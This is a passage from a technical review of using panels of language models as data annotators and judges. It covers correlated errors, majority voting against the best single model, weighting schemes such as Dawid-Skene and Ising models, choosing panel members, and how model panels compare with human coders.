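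Many of the shared errors were also on items that divided people. All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, of which 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement and only 5 from the third with the least. On 22 of the 51, no label was chosen by even half the annotators. On average, 35% of people chose the same label as the panel. When all nine models choose a label that a third of people also chose, Kohli's method counts nine errors, which raises phi.

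The prompt may have contributed too. The models had to answer "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", which the prompt did not define, whereas the human annotators decided whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Kohli chose the technical terms because models learn them from their training data. If the models apply "contradiction" more broadly than the annotators applied "definitely incorrect", they will all be marked wrong on the same items.

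Ambiguity doesn't account for the whole result, though. Kohli found that the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, where errors aren't defined by a human plurality, it was worth only 1.99.

It is less clear how much of the correlation comes from misconceptions and how much from difficulty, since hard items produce errors in every model, even models with nothing else in common. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar human disagreement, and the average phi dropped from 0.391 to 0.060, which suggests that difficulty explains little. But human disagreement is a crude guide to what is difficult for models. An item that people all agree on may depend on an unusual idiom that most models misread. The shuffling would class that item as easy, so the models' errors on it would be attributed to something other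 than difficulty.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the models. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the distribution of its hundred human labels, which assumes that it doesn't matter who gave which label. Real annotators have lasting habits, so two strict ones will tend to err on the same items, whereas a simulated annotator may be strict on one item and lenient on the next. The simulation also scores people against the majority of the same group their labels come from. People may well be more independent than models, but showing this would require tracking each annotator's labels across items.

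The nine models still don't amount to nine independent opinions, because the shortfall is too large and appears on every task. But "two effective votes" describes the variance of the panel's average on these items and with this reference, and doesn't mean that two of the models would have voted as well as all nine.

### When the vote loses to its best member

The vote's biggest loss to a single model in Kohli's study was 6.5 points, on SNLI, and it lost by a similar margin on a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) includes 305 multiple-choice questions that fifteen models answered without internet access. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 also beat the vote. The other eleven models scored lower than the vote, and the average of all fifteen was about 75%,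 so a researcher who picked a model at random would usually have done better with the vote.

Correlated errors explain much of this. Even with accuracies ranging from 57.7% to 90.5%, fifteen models with independent errors would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of questions. Some of the shared failures had little to do with the models' knowledge. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one had an answer option that gave different amounts in words and in figures.

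The paper also notes that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. That doesn't follow, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* shows how much the format matters. At least one model was right on each of 79 graduate-level science questions when they were multiple-choice, but every model was wrong on 10 of them when they required free answers.

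A panel usually does worse than its best member when researchers combine models without regard to accuracy. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) formed every possible panel of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. (This is not the Kim who was lead author of the 2025 study of correlated errors.) The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions; TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions; and MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several documents.

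| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels of three | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Average gain over the best member, in points | −3.7 | −2.7 | −7.1 |
| Panels whose vote beat their best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| The same, with the best member chosen on other questions | 16.15% | 12.81% | 3.42% |

In a panel of three, the majority vote differs from the best member only when the other two are both right and the best member is wrong, or both wrong and the best member is right. Kim found that the other two overruled a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one.

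That imbalance can arise even when errors are independent. If the best of three models is 90% accurate, the other two are 70% accurate, and all err independently, the weaker two correct the best model on 0.1 × 0.7² = 4.9% of items and wrongly overrule it on 0.9 × 0.3² = 8.1%. The vote is therefore 86.8% accurate, below the best model alone. The weaker models would each have to be more than 75% accurate for the vote to beat the best model. Correlation raises that threshold, because a weaker model that shares the best model's errors can't correct them.

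Kim's percentages therefore describe panels of very unequal models as well as sensible ones. Accuracies in the MMLU-Pro pool ranged from 40% to 92%, and nobody who knew those figures would give such models equal votes. The MuSiQue answers are free text, and Kim counted a vote as correct when at least two of the three answers were correct. A real panel would first have to decide which differently worded answers meant the same thing, so the MuSiQue results need further caution.

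### When the vote helps

Content moderation at Pinterest is a more favourable case. The earlier comparison of models with trained reviewers comes from Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues' *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). The table gives more of its results, as percentage-point differences from a single reviewer. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that a rater marks as violations, so a negative difference is an improvement. The three models in the vote were apparently GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

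| | Recall, policy A | False positives, A | F1, A | Recall, policy B | False positives, B | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −7.5 | −0.6 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +8.2 | +3.7 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −4.1 |
| Average of the three | −6.0 | −0.7 | −4.1 | −1.1 | +1.7 | −2.1 |
| Three-model vote | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

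In both policy areas, the vote found more of the violations than the average member did and raised fewer false alarms. A single model can usually reduce false alarms by flagging less, but it then misses more violations. The vote improved both because the models made different mistakes. Gemini flagged too much and the other two mostly flagged too little, so the vote could correct some of the errors on each side.

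In Dobi and colleagues' table, Gemini alone had a higher F1 than the human reviewer in both policy areas, and a higher F1 than the vote. They nonetheless write that the best individual models trail the reviewer and that the vote recovers most of the gap. But Pinterest wants to know how often users see violations, and for this purpose the vote's lower false positive rate probably matters more than Gemini's higher F1. If one view in a thousand is of a violation, a false positive rate of just 0.1% nearly doubles the measured figure. The vote's false positive rate was 6 points lower than Gemini's in area A and about 3 points lower in area B.

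Panels of strong models sometimes score slightly higher than their best member. On the 359 multiple-choice questions of *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, the best model scored 90.0%. A vote of the top three scored the same, and votes of the top five and top seven each scored 91.1%. The gain is four questions, which could easily be luck.

### What separates gains from losses

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* gives the clearest evidence that panel members should be similarly accurate. In panels of three drawn from 15 models regardless of accuracy, the vote scored on average 10 points below the best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. A second experiment used six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, and compared combinations of different models with repeated answers from the best one. With three answers on each side, the mixed panel scored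 2.7 points higher on average and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. Errors correlated at 0.42 between different models and at 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model, so the mixed panel had more errors that a vote could correct. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the advantage fell to 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) similarly finds that, in weighted pools of models, giving members about equal weight helped when they had similar accuracy and complementary strengths.

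Scattered errors matter as well, but a high rate of disagreement is poor evidence of them. One of the diversity measures that Kim tested is the share of items that two models don't both get right. Across panels, it correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so the panels it rated most diverse were mostly the weakest. A more relevant quantity is the share of items that two members both get wrong. For a panel of three,

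share the vote gets wrong = 3D − 2F

where D is that share averaged over the three pairs and F is the share that all three get wrong. (An item that all three get wrong appears in all three pairs, so two of those counts have to come off.) Among panels with similar best and average accuracy, those with a higher D tended to gain less from voting on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA (partial correlations of −0.40 and −0.52). On MuSiQue the relationship was weak and uncertain. The formula makes some such relationship inevitable, and it became weaker on all three benchmarks once Kim allowed for the accuracy of every member, so D is better for diagnosing a panel than for predicting exactly how much it will gain.

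Researchers can rely on the best member only if they know which one it is, and the AI-CROWD trial showed that this changes from task to task. Kohli's best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A researcher who chose Claude alone for MNLI because of its SNLI score would have got 68.3%, almost 4 points less than the vote. When Kim chose each panel's best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote scored higher more often than before, but still in fewer than one panel in six.

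A researcher without human labels must effectively choose between the vote and a model picked on reputation. The average panel member is a reasonable stand-in for that model, and the vote beat the average by about 4 points in Kohli's MNLI test and 10 points in the Colombian one. With enough labels to rank the models, the researcher should follow Kim's advice to select the strongest single model on one part of the labelled data and compare it with the vote on another. If the scores are close, the single model is the cheaper choice.

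## Weighting the votes and choosing the panel

A majority vote gives equal weight to a model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. Researchers can try to improve on this by weighting the models' votes unequally or by choosing different models.

### The best weights when errors are independent

Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely. If a rater is right with probability p, its vote multiplies the odds of the answer it chose by p / (1 − p). The odds from independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add. The best rule therefore gives each rater the weight

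weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with the larger total. A rater that is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. A rater that flips a coin gets 0. One that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other answer.

With these weights, a panel whose members are 90%, 70% and 70% accurate no longer does worse than its best member. The two weaker models have a combined weight of 1.69, which is less than the best model's weight, so they cannot outvote it.

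Many raters make one kind of mistake more often than the other, and some labels are rare. The general form, which Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) set out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, allows for both:

log-odds of yes = ln(π / (1 − π)) + Σ ln(α / (1 − β)) over the yes votes + Σ ln((1 − α) / β) over the no votes

Here π is the share of items whose true label is yes, α is a rater's accuracy on those items, and β is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model finds 60% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. A yes from this model multiplies the odds that a post is hateful by 30, while a no only reduces them to 0.41 times their previous value. If 5% of posts are hateful, a single yes raises the probability that a post is hateful from 5% to 61%.

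If the accuracies are known and the raters err independently given the true label, no rule based on the votes can beat these weights. Researchers can estimate the accuracies from a labelled sample. Without one, they often use an algorithm that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979.

### Dawid-Skene step by step

The Dawid-Skene algorithm estimates the labels and the raters' accuracies together, using nothing but the votes. Suppose five models label 100 yes-or-no items. A and B are versions of the same model and always give the same answer, which is right on 70 items. C, D and E are each right on 81, and their errors are roughly independent. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that both labels are equally common and that each model has the same error rate on both. (The full algorithm estimates a separate rate for each label.)

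| How many of C, D and E side with A and B | Items where A and B are right | Items where A and B are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 37 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 3 |
| One | 6 | 12 |
| None | 0 | 15 |

1. *Guess the labels.* The usual first guess is the majority vote. A and B win whenever at least one other model joins them, so they lose only the 15 items in the last row. The vote is right on 85 items.

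2. *Estimate each model's accuracy against the guesses.* A and B match the guessed labels on 85 items, and C, D and E on 78 each. The two worst models now look like the best.

3. *Update the labels.* Each vote from A or B now multiplies the odds by 85/15, or about 5.7, and each vote from the others by 78/22, or about 3.5. On the 15 items in the last row, A and B together contribute a factor of 32 and the other three a factor of 45. The answer of C, D and E keeps the label, but with a probability of only 58%.

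4. *Repeat.* The algorithm uses these probabilities as fractional labels when it estimates the accuracies again. A and B rise to 89% and the others fall to 72%. On the next update, A and B have a factor of 68 against 18, and they win the 15 items on which they were wrong.

| | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C, D and E | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 85% | 78% | 85 |
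| Round 2 | 89% | 72% | 70 |
| Round 3 | 96% | 66% | 70 |
| Final | 100% | 63% | 70 |
| True accuracy | 70% | 81% | |

The algorithm ends up giving the same labels as A and B and estimating that both are perfectly accurate. Because it treats raters as independent, it can only attribute their constant agreement to both being nearly always right. Without B, it gets 91 labels right and estimates every model's accuracy to within about two percentage points. Models that agree on almost every item have much the same effect as exact copies, and they can come from different companies, like the Google and Writer models that made almost identical errors.

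### When unequal weights pay off

Weighting helps most when some raters are much better than others, as in a crowd with many careless workers. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers sorted 3,177 segments of scientific abstracts into five categories, such as background and method, with 20 labels per segment from each of two interfaces. Most workers were right 20% to 30% of the time. With the more advanced interface, and excluding workers who had failed quality checks, a majority vote was 49.0% accurate. The full Dawid-Skene algorithm reached 63.7%, and a version with one error rate per worker reached 81.5%.

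Panels of models gain far less. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) compared Dawid-Skene with a majority vote on three tasks: spotting invented content in dialogue, judging whether answers were true, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The models it used are all old now. With eight to ten small models, Dawid-Skene was 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote, and with five models of around 70 billion parameters, it gained less than half a point.

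The paper's own method weights the models' votes differently for each item, since a model may be good at some topics and bad at others. GPT-2, a small language model, is trained to predict the panel's votes from the item's text, and the method combines its predictions with estimates of each model's skill. The best version beat the small models' majority vote by 4.9 points on dialogue, but by only 1.3 and 0.5 points on the other two tasks. On dialogue, GPT-2 trained on the majority labels alone beat the vote by 2.6 points, so much of the 4.9-point gain came from adding another model that processes the text rather than from weighting the votes better.

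For rating scales, *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a similar method and proves that its advantage over a plain average grows as the judges' reliability varies more. On a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene has to estimate 20 free probabilities per judge. AGORA treats the scale as ordered and needs only five numbers per judge, one for how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality and four for the cutoffs between ratings. It had the highest correlation with human ratings among the score-combining methods tested on three benchmarks. But AGORA also assumes that judges are independent once an item's quality is fixed, so two near-copies could skew its results.

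### Modelling the dependence between votes

Balasubramanian and colleagues drop the independence assumption and use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms influence their neighbours. Write J = 1 for a yes vote and J = 0 for a no. For items whose true label is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

The first sum runs over the judges, and h reflects how inclined each one is to vote yes. The second runs over pairs of judges, and the coupling W is positive if the two tend to vote yes together and negative if they tend not to. Both h and W can depend on the true label.

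To choose a label, compare the probability of the observed votes under yes with their probability under no. In the logarithm of that ratio, each pair of judges contributes

(W under yes − W under no) × JⱼJₖ

If the couplings are the same for both labels, every such term is zero and the rule is linear, a weighted sum of single votes. Its weights still differ from those based on each judge's accuracy alone. A judge that mostly repeats another can get a weight near zero.

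If the couplings depend on the label, the products of votes remain in the rule, which is then quadratic. Suppose two models flag every post that contains a slur, including posts that quote one to condemn it. They then wrongly flag the same acceptable posts, while their votes on hateful posts are less strongly coupled. Two yes votes together are weaker evidence than the separate votes suggest, and the quadratic rule can correct for this by subtracting from the score when both models vote yes.

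An artificial example with three judges shows how badly the independence assumption can fail. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, and judge 2 tends to differ from them. On one item, judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. A rule that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence gives yes a probability of 97%, while the true model gives it 4%.

The example is less alarming than it looks, because this pattern of votes occurs on only about one item in 400, and judges 1 and 3 are wrong far more often than they are right, which would be unusual in a real panel. Across all eight possible patterns, the independence rule is right on 83.8% of items and the best rule on 86.2%, calculated from the paper's probabilities. The best rule always gives the opposite of judge 3's vote, because the other two votes never change the answer.

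The gains on real data were larger. Balasubramanian and colleagues used six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was correct. All the weighted methods learned their weights on 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task.

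| Accuracy | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ising model, same couplings for both labels | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising model, couplings depend on the label | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

This comparison leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show whether any of the four methods justified using six models. The omission matters particularly for the summaries, where 0.68 is a poor result for these models. About half of the summaries were correct, so guessing would score about 0.50.

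### Kohli's test of smarter voting

Kohli applied three weighting methods to the nine-model panel and found almost no benefit. The first was Dawid-Skene, the second weighted each model by its accuracy, and the third chose weights to reduce correlated errors. The second and third methods set their weights using the correct labels for items that were not used for scoring.

| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
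|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the shortfall from independent voting, which Dawid-Skene achieved on AlphaNLI. On MNLI, Dawid-Skene did worse than the plain vote, which can happen when correlated models confirm each other's answers. The correlation-based weights closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lost 2.5 percentage points on AlphaNLI. Kohli calls these weights unstable and concludes that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation.

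That conclusion is broader than the test supports. On MNLI the nine models' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weights equal to accuracy are nearly the same for every model. The five least accurate models together still outweigh the four most accurate, so these weights could break ties but not overturn any clear result. Even log-odds weights would reverse only one of the 126 possible five-to-four splits.

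The two studies are consistent where they overlap. Weighting votes under the independence assumption gained 1 to 3 points for Balasubramanian and colleagues, and between −1.3 and +0.8 for Kohli. The large gains came from the Ising models, which Kohli did not test. The studies also measure success differently, as one reports the gain over a majority vote and the other reports how much of the distance to an ideal panel a method covers, though that ideal is probably out of reach on MNLI.

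A voting rule can repair only some of the damage that correlation does. When two near-copies outvote better models, the votes still contain the right answer, and a rule that discounts the copies can find it. But when every model gives the same wrong answer, the votes look exactly like those on an item that every model got right. On MNLI, Kohli's nine models were unanimously wrong on 29 items and unanimously right on 290, and a rule that uses only the votes can't correct the 29 without getting the 290 wrong. An Ising model's gain therefore depends on how many of the panel's errors come from near-copies outvoting better models.

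Modelling the dependence also takes more data, because there are more parameters to estimate. With six judges and two labels, the label-dependent Ising model has 43 parameters, compared with 13 for the independent model. With nine judges it has 91. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead models hidden factors that affect all the judges, such as a bias towards long answers. Kohli argues that this method faces the same limit, but did not test it either. A team can add any of these methods to its own comparison of the plain vote with the best single model.

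### Choosing the members

Changing the panel can work better than changing the weights. For six of the nine models in Kohli's panel, removing that model alone made the vote more accurate. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, raising accuracy by 1.3 points, although its own accuracy was about average. Its errors were closely correlated with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so its vote mostly reinforced their mistakes.

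Li, Yu and Li reported a much larger search in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (September 2026). They had 32 models label 1,000 items from each ChaosNLI source, and a similar pool label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not. (This is a different Li from the one who compared how prompt wording affects people and models.) The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which are more recent than those in most studies of panels.

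For every item, they subtracted the distribution of human labels from each model's label to find how the model departs from people. Their measure of *spectral diversity* is higher when the models depart from people in more varied ways.

The search started from the five or seven most accurate models and tried every replacement of one or two members. Among the new panels whose vote was more accurate than the original panel's, it picked the most diverse. Across four datasets and two panel sizes, diversity rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Picking the most accurate panel instead raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points and diversity by 11% to 41%.

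The search for diversity removed models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and replaced them with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. On SNLI, the original five were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Plus, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM 5.1. The search dropped Qwen 3.8 Max and Gemini, the most accurate of the 32 models, and added Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 30th, and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked last. The vote still improved slightly, from 86.85% to 87.1%, because the strong models had largely duplicated each other's votes.

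But adding weak models can also make a panel less accurate. On MNLI, a vote of all 32 models was 68.6% accurate, compared with 73.25% for the top five and 72.0% for the best single model.

The accuracy gains are too small to rely on. Li and colleagues scored the panels on the same items they had used to choose them, and a gain of 0.1 percentage points is one item in 1,000. Each search compared 3,645 to 6,475 candidate panels, so some would beat the original by a few items through luck. In a repeat on nearly all the ChaosNLI items, with six of the models replaced, the accuracy gains shrank to between 0.03 and 0.26 points. The gains in diversity held up better, at 24% to 48%.

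In all eight cases, the more diverse panel's shares of votes for each label were closer to the human shares, with squared error falling by 10% to 25%. For a researcher who wants to know how opinion is divided among readers, this matters more than a fraction of a point in accuracy.

The search needs far more labelled data than most teams have. It requires a gold label for every item to measure accuracy, and the distribution of human labels on the same items to measure diversity. The ChaosNLI items had 100 human labels each, or 100,000 per dataset, and the toxicity comments had at least 50 each. With five human labels per item, the diversity measure for the full MNLI panel fell from 4.24 to 3.35, because noise in the human distribution makes all the models appear to deviate from it in the same way.

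Another version needs only one reliable label per item. A team can record which models are wrong on the same items, use half of the labelled data to choose a panel, and compare it on the other half with the most accurate models. This finds redundant models but doesn't show whether the panel reproduces the spread of human opinion.

### Adding people to the panel

People could be valuable panel members even when they are less accurate than the models, if they make different mistakes. The evidence for this is limited and comes mostly from the dataset of scientific abstracts.

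He and colleagues added GPT-4 to the crowd as one more worker. GPT-4 alone matched a biomedical expert's labels on 83.6% of segments. The researchers tried eight ways of combining the labels from each of the two interfaces, and only two of the 16 combinations beat GPT-4 alone. The better one reached 87.5%, compared with 85.9% for a computer science doctoral student who knew the labelling scheme well. The two successful methods were Dawid-Skene with a single error rate per worker and MACE, which estimates how often each worker answers without reading. Both can discount careless workers, but neither beat GPT-4 on labels from the basic interface. Accuracy generally fell as more workers joined.

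*Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation* (Liu and Hou, 2026), a later study of the same data, reports a benefit from combining people with small models. Liu and Hou added the labels of twelve open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to the crowd's. The best three methods of combining these labels reached 84.0%, compared with 81.6% for the best small model, 83.6% for GPT-4 and 46.4% for the crowd alone. A majority vote over the mixture reached 78.1%, less than the best small model.

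Liu and Hou conclude that the mixture beats either group alone, but their results for this dataset don't include a panel of the twelve models without people, so the gain over the best small model could come entirely from combining the models. The lead over GPT-4 is about 13 segments in 3,177, which is too small to count as a difference. Their second dataset can't be used to test the conclusion, because it has no crowd labels and its correct answers are taken from GPT-4.

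A better test would be to run the same models with and without the human labels and score both panels against experts who belong to neither. The human members should also be careful readers, because adding crowd workers who are right a quarter of the time mostly tests how well an algorithm can ignore their labels.

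## How model panels differ from human panels

Adding people to a panel of models is worthwhile only if they label differently from the models, and researchers disagree about how much they do. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers compare different things, namely the panels' majority labels, how often panel members agree with each other, or how their answers spread over the available labels. A panel of models can match a panel of people on one of these and not on the others. Kohli estimates that human panels carry about twice as many effective votes as model panels, but this can't settle the question because Kohli simulated the human panels. Several other studies compared models with actual annotators.

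### Fourteen tasks from political science

The best evidence that models label like people comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who repeated text-classification tasks from 14 published political science studies. Each task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a United Nations speech treats climate change as a security threat. For each task, the researchers gave a codebook and 100 randomly drawn texts to 13 models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers, three doctoral students trained in political science, also labelled the same texts themselves. They did not practise or discuss difficult cases, so they had no instructions that the models lacked.

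Except for Mistral 7B, the oldest model, the models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed best, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and the other twelve models had average alphas with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the remaining seven tasks, the coders averaged only 0.28 with each other, and the same twelve models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

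The models also had trouble with the same texts as the coders. To test this, Nakamura and colleagues set one coder aside, sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed, and compared the models' labels with the third coder's. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they did not. Carelessness alone would not explain this gap, because careless disagreement between two coders would not help predict how well a model matches the third. Pairs of models also disagreed more often on texts that split the coders, giving different labels about 27% of the time, compared with about 8% when the coders were unanimous.

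Some of the disagreement came from a vague codebook. One task asked whether advice to US leaders during Cold War crises dealt with the adversary's domestic politics. With clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions. The coders had an advantage because they wrote the new rules and had already labelled the same texts. Crowd workers, randomly assigned to one version of the codebook or the other, provide a cleaner test. Disagreement among them fell from 0.42 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is unanimity and 0.5 is an even split. Their agreement with the coders rose from 60% to 66%, a change too small to be significant on 20 texts.

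Majority voting raised agreement by similar amounts for the models and the human coders. Alpha with individual coders was 0.07 higher for the models' majority vote than for the average model, and alpha with individual models was 0.08 higher for the coders' majority vote than for the average coder. The models used 13 votes to get about the same gain as the coders got with three, as one would expect if the models' errors overlap more. But the two gains aren't strictly comparable, since one is measured against single coders and the other against single models.

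Crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did. The researchers recruited 165 crowd workers to apply the same codebooks to 20 texts per task, 10 on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. On these texts, the average alpha with the coders was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers.

The coders wrote the paper, so they had a stake in the result. With only 100 texts per task, a few labels can also move alpha a lot when one answer is rare, and the researchers had to reconstruct the codebooks from the published articles. But their checks are reassuring. Five outside specialists each labelled 20 texts from one of two tasks. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most and 60% of the time where the models agreed least, the same rates as the coders. In two further studies with original codebooks and several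 original annotators, GPT-5.5 agreed with those annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other (alphas of about 0.44 against 0.45 in one study and 0.54 against 0.56 in the other).

### Why matching one person is not enough

Nakamura and colleagues call models and people "observationally equivalent". Their main test compares one model with one coder, so a panel can pass it and still vote very differently from a group of people.

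Suppose that nine people label 100 yes-or-no items, and each differs from the usual human label on 20 of them, independently of the others. Two people give the same label when both differ from the usual one or neither does, so they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. Suppose also that nine models all differ from the usual human label on the same 20 items. A model and a person also agree on 68% of items, so the models pass a test that requires them to agree with people as often as people agree with each other. But the models agree with each other on every item, so their majority vote still differs from the usual human label on 20 items, compared with about 2 for the people's majority vote.

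To tell these situations apart, we need to know how often the models agree with each other. We can estimate this roughly by combining the averages in Nakamura and colleagues' paper, but the estimates aren't corrected for agreement by chance.

| How often two raters gave the same label | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two coders | 87% | 75% |
| A model and a coder | 86% | 77% |
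| Two models | 88% | 85% |

On the more reliable tasks, agreement was nearly equal among models, among people, and between the two, as expected if models were equivalent to people. On the less reliable tasks, the models agreed with each other clearly more often than they agreed with people or than people agreed with each other.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar gap in mathematics tutoring. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 labelled why a pupil had gone wrong at each of 100 moments from online lessons. The possible labels included *conceptual gap* (the pupil has a wrong mathematical idea), *procedural slip* (the pupil uses the right method but makes a mistake in carrying it out) and "not applicable" (the transcript contains too little to judge). The models received the full codebook and 17 solved examples. Two researchers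 labelled the same moments independently and then settled their 29 disagreements by discussion, without seeing the models' labels.

Pairs of models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.755 to 0.781, but single models agreed with the researchers' final labels at only 0.524 to 0.597. Carelessness is probably not the main problem, though models may agree with each other more because they are less careless than people. If it were, a vote should have brought the models closer to the human consensus, as it did in the political science tasks. The three-model vote reached 0.568, about the same as the average model and below Gemini alone.

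The vote helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistake. Whatever the researchers' label, the models' most common error was to choose "conceptual gap". They did so in 11 of their 18 verdicts on the six procedural slips. This is a serious error for a tutor, because it means reteaching an idea the pupil already understands.

The human reference in this study is fairly uncertain. The two researchers agreed at a kappa of only 0.588 before their discussion, so a single model was about as close to their final labels as they had been to each other. These models would also look equivalent to people by the test that Nakamura and colleagues used. Cohn and colleagues chose the 100 moments to include many that are hard to classify, so the figures don't apply to ordinary lessons. All three models had the same codebook and examples, so the lean may come partly from those.

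### When people choose "none of these"

The tutoring models often gave a diagnosis when the researchers couldn't. The researchers labelled 21 of the 100 moments "not applicable", but each model used that label for only 9 or 10. In one case, the recording broke off in the middle of a pupil's division, before any answer. The researchers gave no diagnosis, while all three models chose "conceptual gap".

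Models and people differed in much the same way in a study of disinformation. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *From Repetition to Recognition*, used software to extract recurring claims from oil and gas advertisements and from news articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine. Two authors then judged whether each claim could work as a disinformation narrative. If so, they matched it to one of four narratives suggested from existing lists, or marked it as on topic but unlisted, or as off topic. The last two labels matter most because the project's purpose is to find narratives missing from the lists.

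The researchers gave the same task to a panel of eight. Two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, each played four characters: an investigative journalist, a political scientist, a conspiracy researcher and a fact-checker. On the yes-or-no question, the two models' majority answers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the dataset and extraction method. Each model's majority answer agreed with the annotators' at only 0.53 to 0.64, although the two annotators agreed with each other no better (0.50 to 0.58).

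The table adds up the results of all four extraction runs. It counts a claim under a label if at least one annotator chose that label, and shows how many of those claims the panel labelled the same way.

| Annotators' label | Claims | At least one of the eight agreed | At least four agreed | All eight agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic but unlisted | 249 | 107 (43%) | 87 (35%) | 33 (13%) |
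| Off topic | 92 | 21 (23%) | 16 (17%) | 4 (4%) |

Upravitelev and colleagues conclude that such a panel can't replace human annotators in finding new narratives. But these numbers need a human comparison, because the annotators often disagreed about the same labels. Each annotator confirmed only 41% to 44% of the claims that their colleague had marked as unlisted, so on that label the panel was not much worse than another person. For off-topic claims the gap is clearer. There the annotators confirmed 33% and 55% of each other's labels, compared with 17% for half the panel. (The comparison favours the annotators slightly, since the table includes many claims that only one of them had marked.)

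In all four runs, both models chose one of the four suggested narratives more often than either annotator did. Giving a model four characters didn't change this. If a codebook has a "none of these" label, the panel's agreement with humans on that label is worth checking separately, because good agreement on the other labels can hide the problem.

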